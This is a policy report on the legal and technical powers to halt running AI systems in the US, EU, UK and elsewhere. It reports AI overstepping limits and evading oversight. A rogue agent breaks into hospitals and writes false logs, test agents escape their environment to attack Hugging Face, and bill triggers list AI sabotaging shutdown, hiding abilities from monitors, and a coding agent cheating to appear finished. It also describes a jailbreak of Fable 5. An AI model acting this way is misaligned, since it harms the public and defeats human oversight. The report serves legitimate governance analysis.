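Other proposals use different limits or serve different purposes. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes licences that could run out after a set number of calculations or memory transfers, and chips that might slow down instead of stopping. One aim is to make stolen or smuggled chips less useful. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes withholding renewals as a "pause button" that governments or an international body could use to halt large-scale AI development.

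Licensing also creates new dangers, which Petrie examines in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025). A thief who obtained the regulator's signing keys could issue unlimited licences. Someone who destroyed every copy of the keys would disable the chips permanently. A broken connection could stop chips by accident. Petrie suggests storing backup keys in several places, using different keys for different batches of chips, and making licences last for days to allow time to restore communication.

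The last precaution makes a deliberate halt slower. If licences last seven days, a chip will run for another three and a half days on average after the regulator stops renewing them, and longer if it stores spare licences, which the 2024 design recommends to avoid interruptions. This might be fast enough to stop a training run that takes months, but it is far too slow to stop an agent breaking into hospital computers.

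Petrie also proposes that several parties should have to sign each licence. If any three of five parties can renew a licence, it takes three refusals to stop the chips, but if renewal needs four signatures, two refusals are enough. Requiring more signatures protects better against theft of the keys, but it also makes it easier for a few parties to stop the chips by mistake or out of self-interest.

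A licence controls a chip and not the program on it. The regulator would still have to find out which chips the agent was using, and refusing to renew their licences would also stop any other work on those chips. The agent could also move to older chips that need no licence.

No chip maker appears to sell AI chips that depend on renewals of this kind. Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, said in August 2025 that its chips have no kill switches and should not have them. Chips that depend on renewals will remain a proposal unless manufacturers decide to make them or governments require it.

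### Sparing the other tenants

When a shared data centre loses power or its network connections, some of the other tenants can move their work to another site automatically, but the rest lose service. In the Brown case, the hospitals that the agent attacked might depend on the same data centre.

A sudden disconnection can also damage the grid. In each of the Virginia incidents, demand fell by less than 2,000 megawatts, and the regional grid operator, PJM, coped by quickly reducing supply. One of its executives said he worried about what would happen if 3,000 or 5,000 megawatts disappeared at once. NERC, the body responsible for the reliability of the US grid, issued a formal warning about data centres in May 2026. *Why is NERC so worried about data centers?* (Roberts, 2026) explains that large sites dropping off suddenly can set off widespread blackouts. A campus that uses several gigawatts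 is large enough to do this, though one colocation building probably isn't.

A narrower halt also needs less evidence. Suppose stopping the agent would prevent $10 million of harm. Disconnecting the firm's racks by mistake would cost $20,000, and closing the whole building by mistake would cost $20 million. Under the earlier formula for when a halt is worthwhile, the landlord should disconnect the racks if the chance of a real attack is above 0.2%, but close the building only if it is above 67%. If disconnecting the racks had only a 50% chance of stopping the agent, the threshold for disconnecting them would rise to 0.4%.

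If a small first attempt fails, it may alert the agent and give it time to move. The landlord can reduce this risk by unplugging all the firm's network connections at once before touching its machines. Night staff would need an up-to-date record of the firm's cables to do this.

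## Ordering a halt in the United States

If the companies that control a system will not stop it, a government may order them to. No US statute specifies who may order a halt to a running AI system, or what evidence they need. So when the government restricted two of Anthropic's models in June 2026, it used export-control law, which exists to keep sensitive goods and technology from foreign rivals.

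### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5, the version restricted by classifiers, to the public. The same day, it released Mythos 5, with some of those safeguards lifted, to a small group of cyber-defenders and infrastructure companies under a programme it ran with the government. The Commerce Department intervened three days later.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
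|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| 12 June, 5:21 pm Eastern time | Anthropic receives the directive and withdraws both models that day |
| 26 June | The New York Times reports that the government has loosened the restrictions on Mythos |
| 30 June | The government lifts the controls |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns worldwide |

The directive covered every foreign national inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. According to an Axios report that Perez cites, the company had 90 minutes to take Fable down. It could not tell which customers were foreign nationals, so it disabled both models for every customer.

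Anthropic served the models centrally and could withdraw them without another company's help, so the government had to deal with only one company, but it needed that company to obey. Anthropic complied while disputing the order, and a court could hardly have decided a legal challenge within 90 minutes.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) gives the company's side of the dispute. The government's letter did not explain the national-security concern, and officials had described their evidence only orally. Anthropic understood that someone had bypassed Fable's safeguards by asking it to read a specific codebase and fix any flaws. The company reviewed a demonstration in which this method found a few minor vulnerabilities that were already public. Other models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same flaws without a bypass.

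Anthropic added that the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and private testers had spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards before release without finding a universal jailbreak, a method that unlocks a wide range of forbidden abilities. The company conceded that somebody would probably find one eventually, and said it relied on monitoring to catch narrower jailbreaks. It argued that if one narrow jailbreak were enough to recall a model, no developer could release anything new.

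Outsiders cannot settle this dispute, because the government published neither its evidence nor the directive. Anthropic had a product to defend and may not have known everything the government knew. The company later trained a classifier to block the method, which shows that the weakness could be fixed but not how dangerous it was. The testing before launch is also weaker evidence than it might seem, because the demonstration came within three days of the public release.

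The directive fitted the danger poorly because it barred only foreigners. If the trick made Fable useful for hacking, American criminals could use it too. Export-control law would explain the limit. It treats giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States as an export to that person's home country, but it generally does not restrict Americans using an American product at home. The halt stopped everyone from exploiting the reported weakness only because Anthropic could not carry out the directive as written.

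The order also affected people the government had no reason to stop. Cyber-defenders using Mythos 5 lost access to it, including any Americans among them. The ban on foreign employees could have kept some of Anthropic's engineers from helping with the repair.

In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig calls the directive an escalation in the use of export controls and advises AI companies to consider whether they need to check users' nationality. A developer that can do so could keep serving Americans under a future directive of this kind. Most of its US customers would then keep access, but the model would also remain available to any of them who knew the trick.

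Even the directive's legal basis is uncertain, and Perez notes that the government never stated it. A customer who uses Fable 5 over the internet receives text, while the weights stay on the server. The Commerce Department had earlier taken the view that renting out computing capacity is not an export, so Anthropic might have argued that answering a foreigner's question is not one either. But the main export-control statute exempts decisions made under it from the ordinary law on court review of federal agencies, so a company has few grounds to sue.

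Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) summarises a Lawfare article in which Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor, concludes that the government has enormous power to treat advanced AI as a national-security asset but no coherent legal framework for when to use that power. The way access was restored supports his conclusion. Access returned in stages after Anthropic had built its new classifier, a sequence that Perez considers sensible and says most laws on stopping AI neglect. But because the directive was secret, other developers could not learn from it what would trigger a suspension or what they would have to do to end one.

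### What Executive Order 14,409 leaves open

About a week before the directive, President Trump had signed Executive Order 14409, which instructs federal agencies to develop plans for securing frontier models and defending against AI-enabled cyberattacks. The agencies must also create a framework for reviewing frontier models before release. An article from Ted Lieu's office quotes a White House official as saying that they finished the framework by the 1 August deadline, though the government had not published it when the article appeared. Lieu, a Democratic congressman from California, sponsored one of the bills discussed below.

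The order does not name anyone who may halt a model already in use. Under section 3(c), nothing in that section authorises a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for new AI models. Officials cannot base such a requirement on section 3, but their powers under other laws are unchanged. The June directive was therefore compatible with the order, but the order could not be its legal basis.

Perez considers Section 4 the part closest to a power of interruption. It directs the Attorney General to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into or damage computers, under existing laws on identity fraud, computer crime and wire fraud. Prosecutors can act against a person who sends an agent to attack a hospital, but they would have more trouble with the Brown University case, where the firm did not know what its agent was doing and may have lacked the criminal intent those laws require.

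The government can also ask a company to halt voluntarily. In late June it asked OpenAI to delay GPT-5.6, and OpenAI objected but staggered the release, finishing it in July. Perez traces the government's leverage to voluntary testing agreements that OpenAI and Anthropic signed in August 2024, and that Microsoft, Google and xAI had joined in some form by May 2026. A request can work quickly and requires no legal finding, but the government has nothing to enforce if the company refuses. Requests probably work best before a release, when complying means losing future sales rather than existing customers.

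### Other federal powers

Several older laws would let federal officials stop part of an AI system. None was written to stop a general-purpose model.

| Power | What officials could stop | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency economic powers (the International Emergency Economic Powers Act) | Dealings in which a foreign person has an interest | The threat must come largely from outside the United States |
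| Wartime communications powers (section 706 of the Communications Act) | Network facilities | For wire networks, the President must proclaim a state or threat of war |
| Consumer protection (the Federal Trade Commission Act) | A company's unfair or deceptive use of AI | Investigations often take years, and an urgent stop needs a court |
| Search warrants | An agent's tools on computers it has broken into | Investigators must show a judge probable cause that someone committed a crime |
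| Product safety laws | AI inside cars, aircraft or medical devices | They do not reach a model outside the product |
| Government purchasing rules | Federal agencies' own use of a product | Other customers can keep using it |

A 2021 operation suggests that search warrants could be more useful than they look. Hackers had exploited flaws in Microsoft's Exchange email software and left hidden access points on many organisations' servers. Under a search warrant, the FBI connected to hundreds of these servers in the United States and removed the access points, often before the owners knew about them. The agent in the Brown case also leaves logins at a few hundred organisations, and a similar warrant might let the FBI cancel many of them in one operation. Investigators would first need a list of the logins, and would still have to stop the agent itself.

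Consumer protection law is much slower. In December 2023 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) announced a settlement banning the pharmacy chain Rite Aid from using facial recognition for security for five years, after its system had wrongly flagged customers as shoplifters. Rite Aid had already stopped using the system in 2020, so the ban only kept it from starting again.

TechRound's *Should Governments Have The Power To Switch Off The World’s Most Powerful* reports that the Pentagon tried to blacklist Anthropic under a purchasing law it had previously reserved for foreign adversaries, and that a federal judge found this was probably unlawful retaliation for the company's speech. Even a valid blacklisting would have ended purchases only by the department and some of its contractors, and everyone else could have kept using Claude.

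The federal government has trouble ordering a halt because each of its powers covers only one kind of target or user. The licensed agent runs for an American firm, in an American building, on a model that is not part of any regulated product. Export controls and emergency economic powers are poorly suited to it, and wartime powers don't apply because there is no war. A court order, such as a warrant, seems the most realistic route, but a judge would want evidence that somebody would first have to collect.

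### The AI Kill Switch Act

H.R. 9917, the AI Kill Switch Act, would give the Department of Homeland Security a new power specifically for AI, which it would exercise through the director of its cybersecurity agency, CISA. Lieu introduced the bill on 23 July 2026 with Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican. The details below come from the sponsor's draft, the US House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), dated 13 July.

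The bill would cover an AI system if the computing power used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at US cloud prices. It would cover a company that operates such a system, offers it to others through a hosted service or similar means, and, together with its affiliates, earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. The department would have to update these definitions by rule within 90 days of enactment and every year after that.

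A covered company would have to be able to stop the model from producing output, cut off users' access, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the system down. The department would also have to consider requiring milder steps, such as slowing a model, disabling one of its abilities or moving customers to an earlier version. The draft calls this a "graduated deployment-corrections framework", which closely matches the approach O'Brien, Ee and Williams proposed in 2023.

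*What triggers an order.* The department could issue an order once it determined that a covered incident had occurred. The draft lists four kinds:

- The system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- It does something its developer or operator did not intend, and at least 10 people die or the economic damage reaches $100 million.
- It hides an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
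- It pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the draft calls a loss-of-control scenario.

Incidents during red-teaming (deliberate attempts to find a system's flaws) or other structured testing do not count.

The Secretary of Homeland Security would consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, then order action proportionate to the incident. The company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and would have to obey the order in the meantime. If the Secretary did not answer within five days, the request would fail automatically. The company could also petition the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days of the order.

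*What disobedience costs.* Fines could reach $2 million a day for most violations and $20 million a day for violating the emergency provisions.

Only one of the bill's four kinds of incident requires any harm, although Tom's Hardware's *Kill switches for most powerful AI models proposed by Bipartisan bill* describes the trigger as catastrophic harm from a deployed model. The fourth kind is very broad. It could cover a coding agent that cheats on a customer's task to make its work look finished, because the agent is arguably pursuing a goal nobody intended. The proportionality requirement should prevent a shutdown over something so small, but the department decides what is proportionate.

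The draft bill would also let the department issue an order only after an incident had happened. A company would have to be able to respond to a credible risk, but the department could not order it to do so. The bill would probably not have authorised the Fable 5 suspension. The government was concerned that people could misuse the model, and nobody had publicly shown that the model had hidden anything, resisted a shutdown or caused a disaster.

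The revenue test raises a second doubt about that case. Fable 5 went on sale in June 2026, so it earned nothing in 2025. If the $500 million must come from the particular system, every new model would be exempt until at least the January after its release. If revenue from all of a company's covered models counts, Anthropic could qualify from the day of release. The draft's phrase "from such technology" could support either reading, and the department could presumably settle the point by rule.

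The attack on Hugging Face would also be a hard case. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that it began inside a test and involved a model that OpenAI had not released. OpenAI could have argued that everything its agents did was part of structured testing. The department could have replied that the draft defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, which the agents had left.

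In the Brown case, the mid-sized firm would almost certainly fall below the revenue threshold. The developer might exceed it, but it cannot stop the firm's copy. The landlord and the network companies would have no duties under the bill, because they neither operate the model nor offer it. A large cloud company that sells access to someone else's model could be covered if it earned enough from doing so.

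The fines may be too small for the biggest companies. A fine of $20 million a day comes to $7.3 billion a year, so a company whose model brings in more than that could pay the fine out of the model's revenue. The fine could still exceed the model's profit, which would be much less than its revenue. The department could also ask the Attorney General to sue, and a judge could then punish continued defiance as contempt. But the department could impose the fine only after notice and a hearing, which is slow in an emergency.

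The draft also excuses a violation caused by a technical defect if the company corrects the defect within 30 days of discovering it. Read literally, this could let a company whose shutdown mechanism failed during an emergency escape the fine by repairing the mechanism within that period. The exception makes sense for a late report or a faulty record, but it weakens the incentive to test a shutdown mechanism before anyone needs it.

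The bill's procedure would still be clearly better than the June directive's. It names the official who decides, lists the grounds for an order, requires a report to Congress and lets the company go to court. But it sets no time limit on an order and no conditions for lifting one.

Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026) reports concerns that the bill is a knee-jerk reaction to the Hugging Face attack. The draft is dated a week before OpenAI connected its agents with the attack, which suggests otherwise.

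### Other bills in Congress

Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, proposed a simpler rule in his AI Emergency Button Act. The bill would require anyone selling an advanced AI model in the United States to build in a kill switch, but the company would decide when to use it. On 16 September 2026, Kennedy asked the Senate to speed the bill through by unanimous consent, which a single objection can block. Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) reports that Rand Paul of Kentucky objected. Paul asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions, and he proposed a bipartisan committee to study the risks first. Kennedy refused because he thought another study would add delay.

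Kennedy's approach would add little for the largest developers, which can already withdraw models they serve themselves. It could matter more for smaller sellers that have never built the means to do so. It would not help when a company can stop its model but decides not to.

The Stop Rogue AI Act is a bill from Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican. Axios' *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that it would direct the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal standards body, to publish standards and guidelines on how organisations keep track of the AI agents on their networks, check who built them and monitor what they do. *Gottheimer Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Stop Rogue AI Agents* (2026), from Gottheimer's office, argues that most organisations cannot reliably tell how many unauthorised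 agents are running in their systems.

This bill gives nobody the power to order a halt, but it might help the hospitals in the Brown case more than either kill-switch bill would. A hospital that could recognise an agent in its own network and identify the firm that built it could warn that firm. That depends on organisations following the guidelines and on the agent leaving some trace of its origin.

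The FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, comes from Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. It is mainly about audits, but WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reports that it would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a company's AI development if the company's actions posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". The government could then act before any incident occurred, which Lieu's bill would not allow. The two powers would cover different situations, because stopping development is different from stopping a model that customers already use.

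| Bill | Who could order a halt | When | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Secretary of Homeland Security | After a covered incident | In the House Homeland Security Committee in late November 2026 |
| AI Emergency Button Act | The company itself | When the company chooses | Fast-track request blocked in the Senate on 16 September |
| Stop Rogue AI Act | Nobody | Does not apply | Announced in early September; no sign of a vote since |
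| FRONTIER Act | Secretary of Commerce, over development | On an imminent catastrophic risk | Introduced in July; sponsors were still revising it in November |

Lieu's bill had cosponsors from both parties by early October, according to PolicyRisk. House Democrats elected him chair of their caucus on 18 November, and he wants the bill passed before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. If it has not become law by then, it will lapse and its supporters will have to introduce it again.

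### State law and federal pre-emption

California came close to requiring a shutdown capability in 2024, when its legislature passed SB 1047. Before training a covered model, a developer would have needed to be able to promptly carry out a "full shutdown". This meant stopping the model's training, the model itself and all its derivatives, but only where the developer controlled them, so the duty would not have covered a copy like the licensed agent's. Developers would also have had to state in advance when they would use the capability, and to consider whether a shutdown might disrupt critical infrastructure.

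SB 1047 would also have required any company running a large computing cluster to be able to shut down the machines of any customer that used enough computing power to train a covered model. The bill gave no official the power to shut down a model directly, but the state's attorney general could have sought a court order against a developer that broke the law.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He objected that it singled out the largest and most expensive models, although smaller ones could be just as harmful, and that it did not consider whether a model was used in a dangerous setting. A year later he signed SB 53, which requires developers to publish safety frameworks and report incidents but does not require a shutdown capability.

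State attorneys general can still use general consumer protection law to ask a court to stop a harmful product. Some federal proposals would limit even this power. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* describes a draft federal bill from June 2026 that would let the federal government freeze a state's lawsuit against an AI company by filing its own. A federal lawsuit could then block a state's request for an urgent halt before a judge ruled on it.

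Obernolte and Trahan developed the FRONTIER Act from that draft. As introduced, the bill would bar states from imposing new substantive duties on AI developers concerning risk transparency, outside audits or incident reporting. A state law requiring developers to keep a shutdown capability does not clearly fall into any of these categories, but a developer would have a reason to argue that it did. In November Trahan circulated a summary of a revised version that would keep state laws that give more protection than the federal law. Lieu also wants federal rules to be a minimum that states may exceed.

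President Trump tried to restrain state AI regulation without Congress. In a December 2025 executive order, he told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and he threatened to withhold federal broadband money from some states. An executive order cannot by itself cancel a state law, so the laws already in force still applied unless a court or Congress intervened.

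### The Cruise suspension

States have more power over AI when it is part of something they already license. In 2023 California used that power against Cruise, a robotaxi company owned by General Motors. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decided whether driverless cars could use its roads, while the California Public Utilities Commission decided whether they could carry paying passengers. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), a federal agency, handled vehicle safety defects nationwide. San Francisco's firefighters had complained that the cars got in their way, but the city had no permit to withdraw.

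These agencies did not always agree. On 10 August the commission voted to let Cruise charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour. Eight days later, after a Cruise car collided with a fire engine, the DMV asked the company to halve its fleet while the department investigated, and Cruise agreed.

On 2 October a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car struck her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over. The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October with immediate effect, and the commission suspended its passenger permit the same day.

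| Party | What it could stop | What it did in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| DMV | Driverless cars on California's roads | Suspended the permits on 24 October |
| Public Utilities Commission | Passenger service in California | Suspended the permit on 24 October |
| NHTSA | Cars with a safety defect, nationwide | Opened an investigation in October; Cruise recalled 950 cars in November |
| Cruise | Its whole fleet | Paused driverless service nationwide on 26 October |

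California's Department of Motor Vehicles could take Cruise's driverless cars off the state's roads by itself. The California Public Utilities Commission could stop them from carrying passengers but not from driving. Neither agency had any power over Cruise's cars in Texas or Arizona. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration had authority over those cars, but a recall usually begins with an investigation and ends with a repair, which in this case was a software update. Only Cruise could stop the whole fleet at once, and it did so two days after California acted.

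An advantage of dividing power in this way was that the DMV could stop the cars without the commission's agreement. But it also meant that agencies could hold different evidence. The DMV said that Cruise had first shown it video that ended when the car stopped, and that the department learned about the dragging from another government agency. Cruise insisted that it had shown the department the full video. Later, a law firm that Cruise hired found that employees had tried to play the full video to regulators over a faulty internet connection, and had not told them that the car had dragged the woman. The suspension came 22 days after the crash.

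## Ordering a halt in the European Union, the United Kingdom and Asia

The European Union, South Korea, Vietnam and China have passed AI laws that let officials order some kind of halt. The United Kingdom has not, although its Parliament debated the idea for much of 2026. The existing powers mostly let officials take a product off the market or suspend a service, and few are aimed at a program that is already running.

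### How the EU divides the power

The European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) calls the enforcement model of the EU's AI Act hybrid. The European Commission, the EU's executive, supervises general-purpose models such as GPT-5, mainly through its AI Office. National market surveillance authorities supervise most AI systems, meaning the products and services that companies build on models. According to JD Supra's *The EU AI Act*, only the Commission can enforce the rules on general-purpose models, so a national authority that traces a danger to a model has to refer the matter to the Commission.

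The Commission can demand documents from the model's provider and test the model itself. The European Commission's *Article 93* page then lists three things it may request "where necessary and appropriate":

- measures to comply with the provider's legal duties
- measures to reduce a danger, if the Commission's tests have raised serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk across the EU
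- restricting the model's availability, withdrawing it or recalling it

The AI Office may first hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider. If the provider offers to reduce the risk, the Commission can make that offer binding and close the matter. None of these steps has a fixed deadline, so the Commission could act within days or negotiate for months.

Article 93 refers to requests, but Perez notes that a provider that refuses one faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million. The $20 million daily fine in the American AI Kill Switch Act would exceed that in about a month, so the EU fine may deter the largest developers even less than the American one.

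National authorities have a wider choice of measures against AI systems. Under Article 79 of the EU AI Act, they can require a company to correct, withdraw or recall a system that breaks the Act and endangers health, safety or fundamental rights. Article 82 covers high-risk systems that comply with the Act but are still dangerous. Article 83 covers paperwork failures, such as missing technical documentation, which can also lead to a recall.

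Withdrawing an AI system keeps it from reaching new customers, while recalling it can include "disabling the use" of copies that customers already have. The Act defines both terms for AI systems but not for models, so it is less clear what a company would have to do to recall a model that its customers run themselves.

### What companies must be able to do

The Act also places three halting duties on companies, all of which concern high-risk systems.

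Under Article 14(4)(e), the provider must build the system so that the person overseeing it can interrupt it "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" and bring it to a halt in a safe state. The provider must also explain its oversight measures in the instructions for use. The Act does not define "safe state". For software that sorts emergency calls, the term would presumably mean that human dispatchers have taken over, because callers would otherwise be left waiting.

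Under Article 20, a provider that has reason to think its system breaks the Act must immediately correct, disable, withdraw or recall it. The provider must then tell its distributors and deployers. If the system is dangerous, the provider must also investigate the cause and inform the authorities.

Under Article 26(5), a deployer must suspend its use of a system if it has reason to think the system may be dangerous when used as instructed. It must also tell the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority.

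Perez objects that no public authority has any power over the stop button. An authority that wants a system stopped has to go through the recall procedure, which the Act does not link to the stop button. He describes the text accurately, but an order to disable a system's use could have much the same result, since the company would probably use the stop function to obey it. A more serious weakness is that each company decides whether it has reason to stop, an arrangement that would not help against the false logs in the Brown University case.

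### A dangerous product in one member state

Suppose that in 2028 ambulance services in Spain, Portugal and Germany use an Irish company's software to sort emergency calls by urgency. The software relies on an American developer's general-purpose model, and after an update to the model, the software starts marking some heart attacks as minor. The Act lists sorting emergency calls as a high-risk use, so all the duties above apply.

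| Step | Who acts | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Suspend the software and tell the Irish company and the Spanish authority | Spanish ambulance service | Without undue delay |
| 2. Repair, disable, withdraw or recall the software, and warn other customers | Irish company | Immediately |
| 3. Investigate, and tell the Commission and other states if the problem extends beyond Spain | Spanish authority | No fixed limit |
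| 4. Carry out the correction the authority demands | Irish company | At most 15 working days |
| 5. If the company fails to do so, ban, withdraw or recall the software in Spain and notify the Commission and other states | Spanish authority | No fixed limit for the measure; notification without undue delay |
| 6. Object to the Spanish measure | Any other member state, or the Commission | Three months from notification |
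| 7. If anyone objects, decide whether the measure was justified | Commission | Six months from notification |
| 8. If the measure stands, restrict the software everywhere in the EU | All member states | Without undue delay |

If everyone cooperates, the ambulance service could stop using the software within minutes, and the Irish company could disable it across Europe the same day. If the company refuses, it could take nearly four months before every state has to act, or nearly seven if somebody objects. The company has up to three weeks from the authority's demand to comply, and the other states then have three months to object.

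The Spanish ban stays in force while the Commission considers an objection. If the Commission finds the ban unjustified, Spain has to withdraw it. Portugal and Germany can also investigate and act without waiting for the Commission. The slow part of the procedure therefore delays only a common European decision, although patients in a state that chose to wait would remain at risk.

Spain can also act faster than the table shows. Under EU product law, a company normally has at least ten working days to respond before an authority acts against it, but in an urgent case the authority can act without waiting. The deadline for objections falls to 30 days, and the deadline for the Commission's decision to 60, when the system violates one of the Act's prohibitions, such as the ban on harmful manipulation. These shorter deadlines would not apply to a faulty ambulance program.

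Spain's order would have less effect in other states if the software met every legal requirement. Spain could still order the Irish company to remove the danger, and would have to inform the Commission and the other states immediately. But Perez points out that the Commission would then decide only whether Spain's measure was justified, and could propose other measures. The other states would have no automatic duty to follow Spain.

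The American developer has little part in this procedure, even though its update caused the fault. The Spanish authority cannot order it to reverse the update. If the authority cannot get the information it needs about the model, it can ask the AI Office, which has 30 days to supply what it considers relevant. The Commission could then use its own powers over the model. It would probably ask for a repair, since withdrawing the model would also stop every other product that depends on it.

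The Irish company can disconnect its software from the model but cannot fix the model. Perez describes a related problem with rebranding. A company that puts its own name on a high-risk system, or substantially modifies it, takes over the legal role of provider. The original company must then cooperate with the new provider and give it technical access, but no longer has the provider's duty to take corrective action, so responsibility for stopping a system can pass to a company that is less able to stop it.

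Perez also observes that the Act sets the order in which the parties are told about a danger but not the order in which they should act. None of them has to confirm that the system has stopped running. This is a small risk in the ambulance case, because dispatchers would notice if the software kept sorting calls, but an agent that can start copies of itself might keep running without anyone noticing.

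Most of these rules would probably not apply to the licensed agent in the Brown case, even if it ran in Europe. Commercial cyber operations are not on the Act's list of high-risk uses, so the firm would have no duty to build a stop function or suspend the agent. The Commission could pressure the model's original developer, but that developer has no control over the firm's copy.

### What applies now

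The powers of the Commission and the national authorities took effect on 2 August 2026. The duties on companies were due to start the same day, but the July 2026 amendment, known as the Digital Omnibus, postponed them.

| Provision | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Commission's power over general-purpose models (Article 93) | 2 August 2026 |
| National authorities' powers over systems (Articles 79 to 83) | 2 August 2026 |
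| Stop function, corrective action and suspension of use (Articles 14, 20 and 26), for listed uses such as hiring | 2 December 2027 |
| The same duties, for AI in regulated products such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

National authorities therefore have enforcement powers but few rules to enforce for now. A recital reproduced by Springlex (2024) applies the procedure to dangerous high-risk systems, prohibited systems, and dangerous systems that break the transparency rules. An authority will find it hard to show that a high-risk system breaks the Act before December 2027, because the main rules for these systems do not apply until then. Even after that, most high-risk systems already on the market will stay exempt until somebody significantly changes their design.

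The Commission is in a stronger position because general-purpose models have had to follow the Act since August 2025, though models released before then have until August 2027 to comply.

Neither the Commission nor any national authority appears to have used these powers to halt a model or system by late November 2026. Authorities have used older laws instead. In March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy for about four weeks. The order was based on privacy law, which still applies to AI products that process personal data and may be more useful than the AI Act to a regulator that needs to act before 2027.

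### The United Kingdom's proposed shutdown power

British ministers have no power written for AI, but they could adapt several existing ones. According to an article on Mondaq, the Export Control Act 2002 covers technology with both civilian and military uses, which could include AI. The Act would let the government block transfers abroad but not directly stop a British company from using a British model at home. As with the American directive against Fable 5, employees overseas could lose access.

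Under the UK's Communications Act 2003, a minister can direct the communications regulator to suspend a network or communications service to protect public safety or national security. That might isolate an agent without switching it off. The broader Civil Contingencies Act 2004 lets the government make regulations lasting up to 30 days when an emergency threatens serious damage to human welfare. No government has used this power, even during the Covid-19 pandemic, so officials would have to work out how to apply it to a data centre during the emergency.

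The Labour MP Alex Sobel tried to create a dedicated power in 2026 by amending the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which would extend Britain's cybersecurity rules to data centres, among others. *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* would have let the government write regulations under which a minister could direct the shutdown of a data centre or of AI systems that it hosts.

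The minister would have needed reasonable grounds to believe that an important computer network had been compromised, that an AI system in a data centre had caused or contributed to this, and that the result posed a catastrophic risk to critical infrastructure, national security or human life on a large scale. The minister would have had to report to Parliament within seven days of the order and try to arrange a debate.

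The clause covered practical matters that most AI laws leave out. The regulations would have had to require data centres to install shutdown equipment, keep a secure line to the minister and hold regular exercises. After a shutdown, a data centre would have had to report on the incident and act to prevent another before it reopened. If an operator disobeyed, officials could have closed the premises or turned off the machines themselves. The operator could then have asked the High Court to cancel those measures or award compensation. The clause offered no such special route to an operator that obeyed the original order.

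Its definitions might not have covered the agent in the Brown case. The clause covered AI systems available to a substantial number of people in the UK, or to companies that run essential services, but the Brown firm keeps its agent for its own use. A minister could argue that an agent inside hundreds of hospitals and utilities has become "available" to them, but this stretches the word's meaning. The clause would have covered the host, which no AI law in force does.

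Eleven other MPs from several parties supported the amendment, but the government did not endorse it, according to Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems*. The Commons debated the Bill's new clauses on 16 June. Valerie Vaz MP's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* lists votes from the final Commons stages, but none on Sobel's clause. The Commons then passed the Bill at third reading without a vote.

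In September the Liberal Democrat peer Tim Clement-Jones proposed a similar power in the House of Lords. He called it a "vital safety net" for use only as a last resort, according to TechRadar's *Lords call for a 'kill switch' on powerful AI systems*. Sobel was planning a separate AI Security Bill, which would aim to stop the development of superintelligent AI rather than halt systems already in use.

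In ITPro's *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*, a British cloud provider objects that the country also needs to rely less on foreign technology. A British shutdown power would protect the country from a dangerous system, but the loss of Fable 5 in June showed that another government could take away a system British users wanted to keep. The Mondaq article warns that hosting a model in Britain would not prevent this, because the foreign supplier can still connect to the data centre and shut the service down. That is true of a service the supplier manages, but less so of a private installation the supplier cannot access.

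Ministers have since moved closer to the campaigners' position. On 4 September, Howse (2026) reported in *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill* that ministers were exploring powers to restrict access to AI systems that pose serious national-security risks. According to HSF Kramer's *Cyber Monthly Wrap-up (UK, EMEA And The US)* (2026), the government said on 12 October that it would consider strengthening the Bill, and that the National Cyber Security Centre and the AI Security Institute were studying how to respond to incidents involving autonomous agents.

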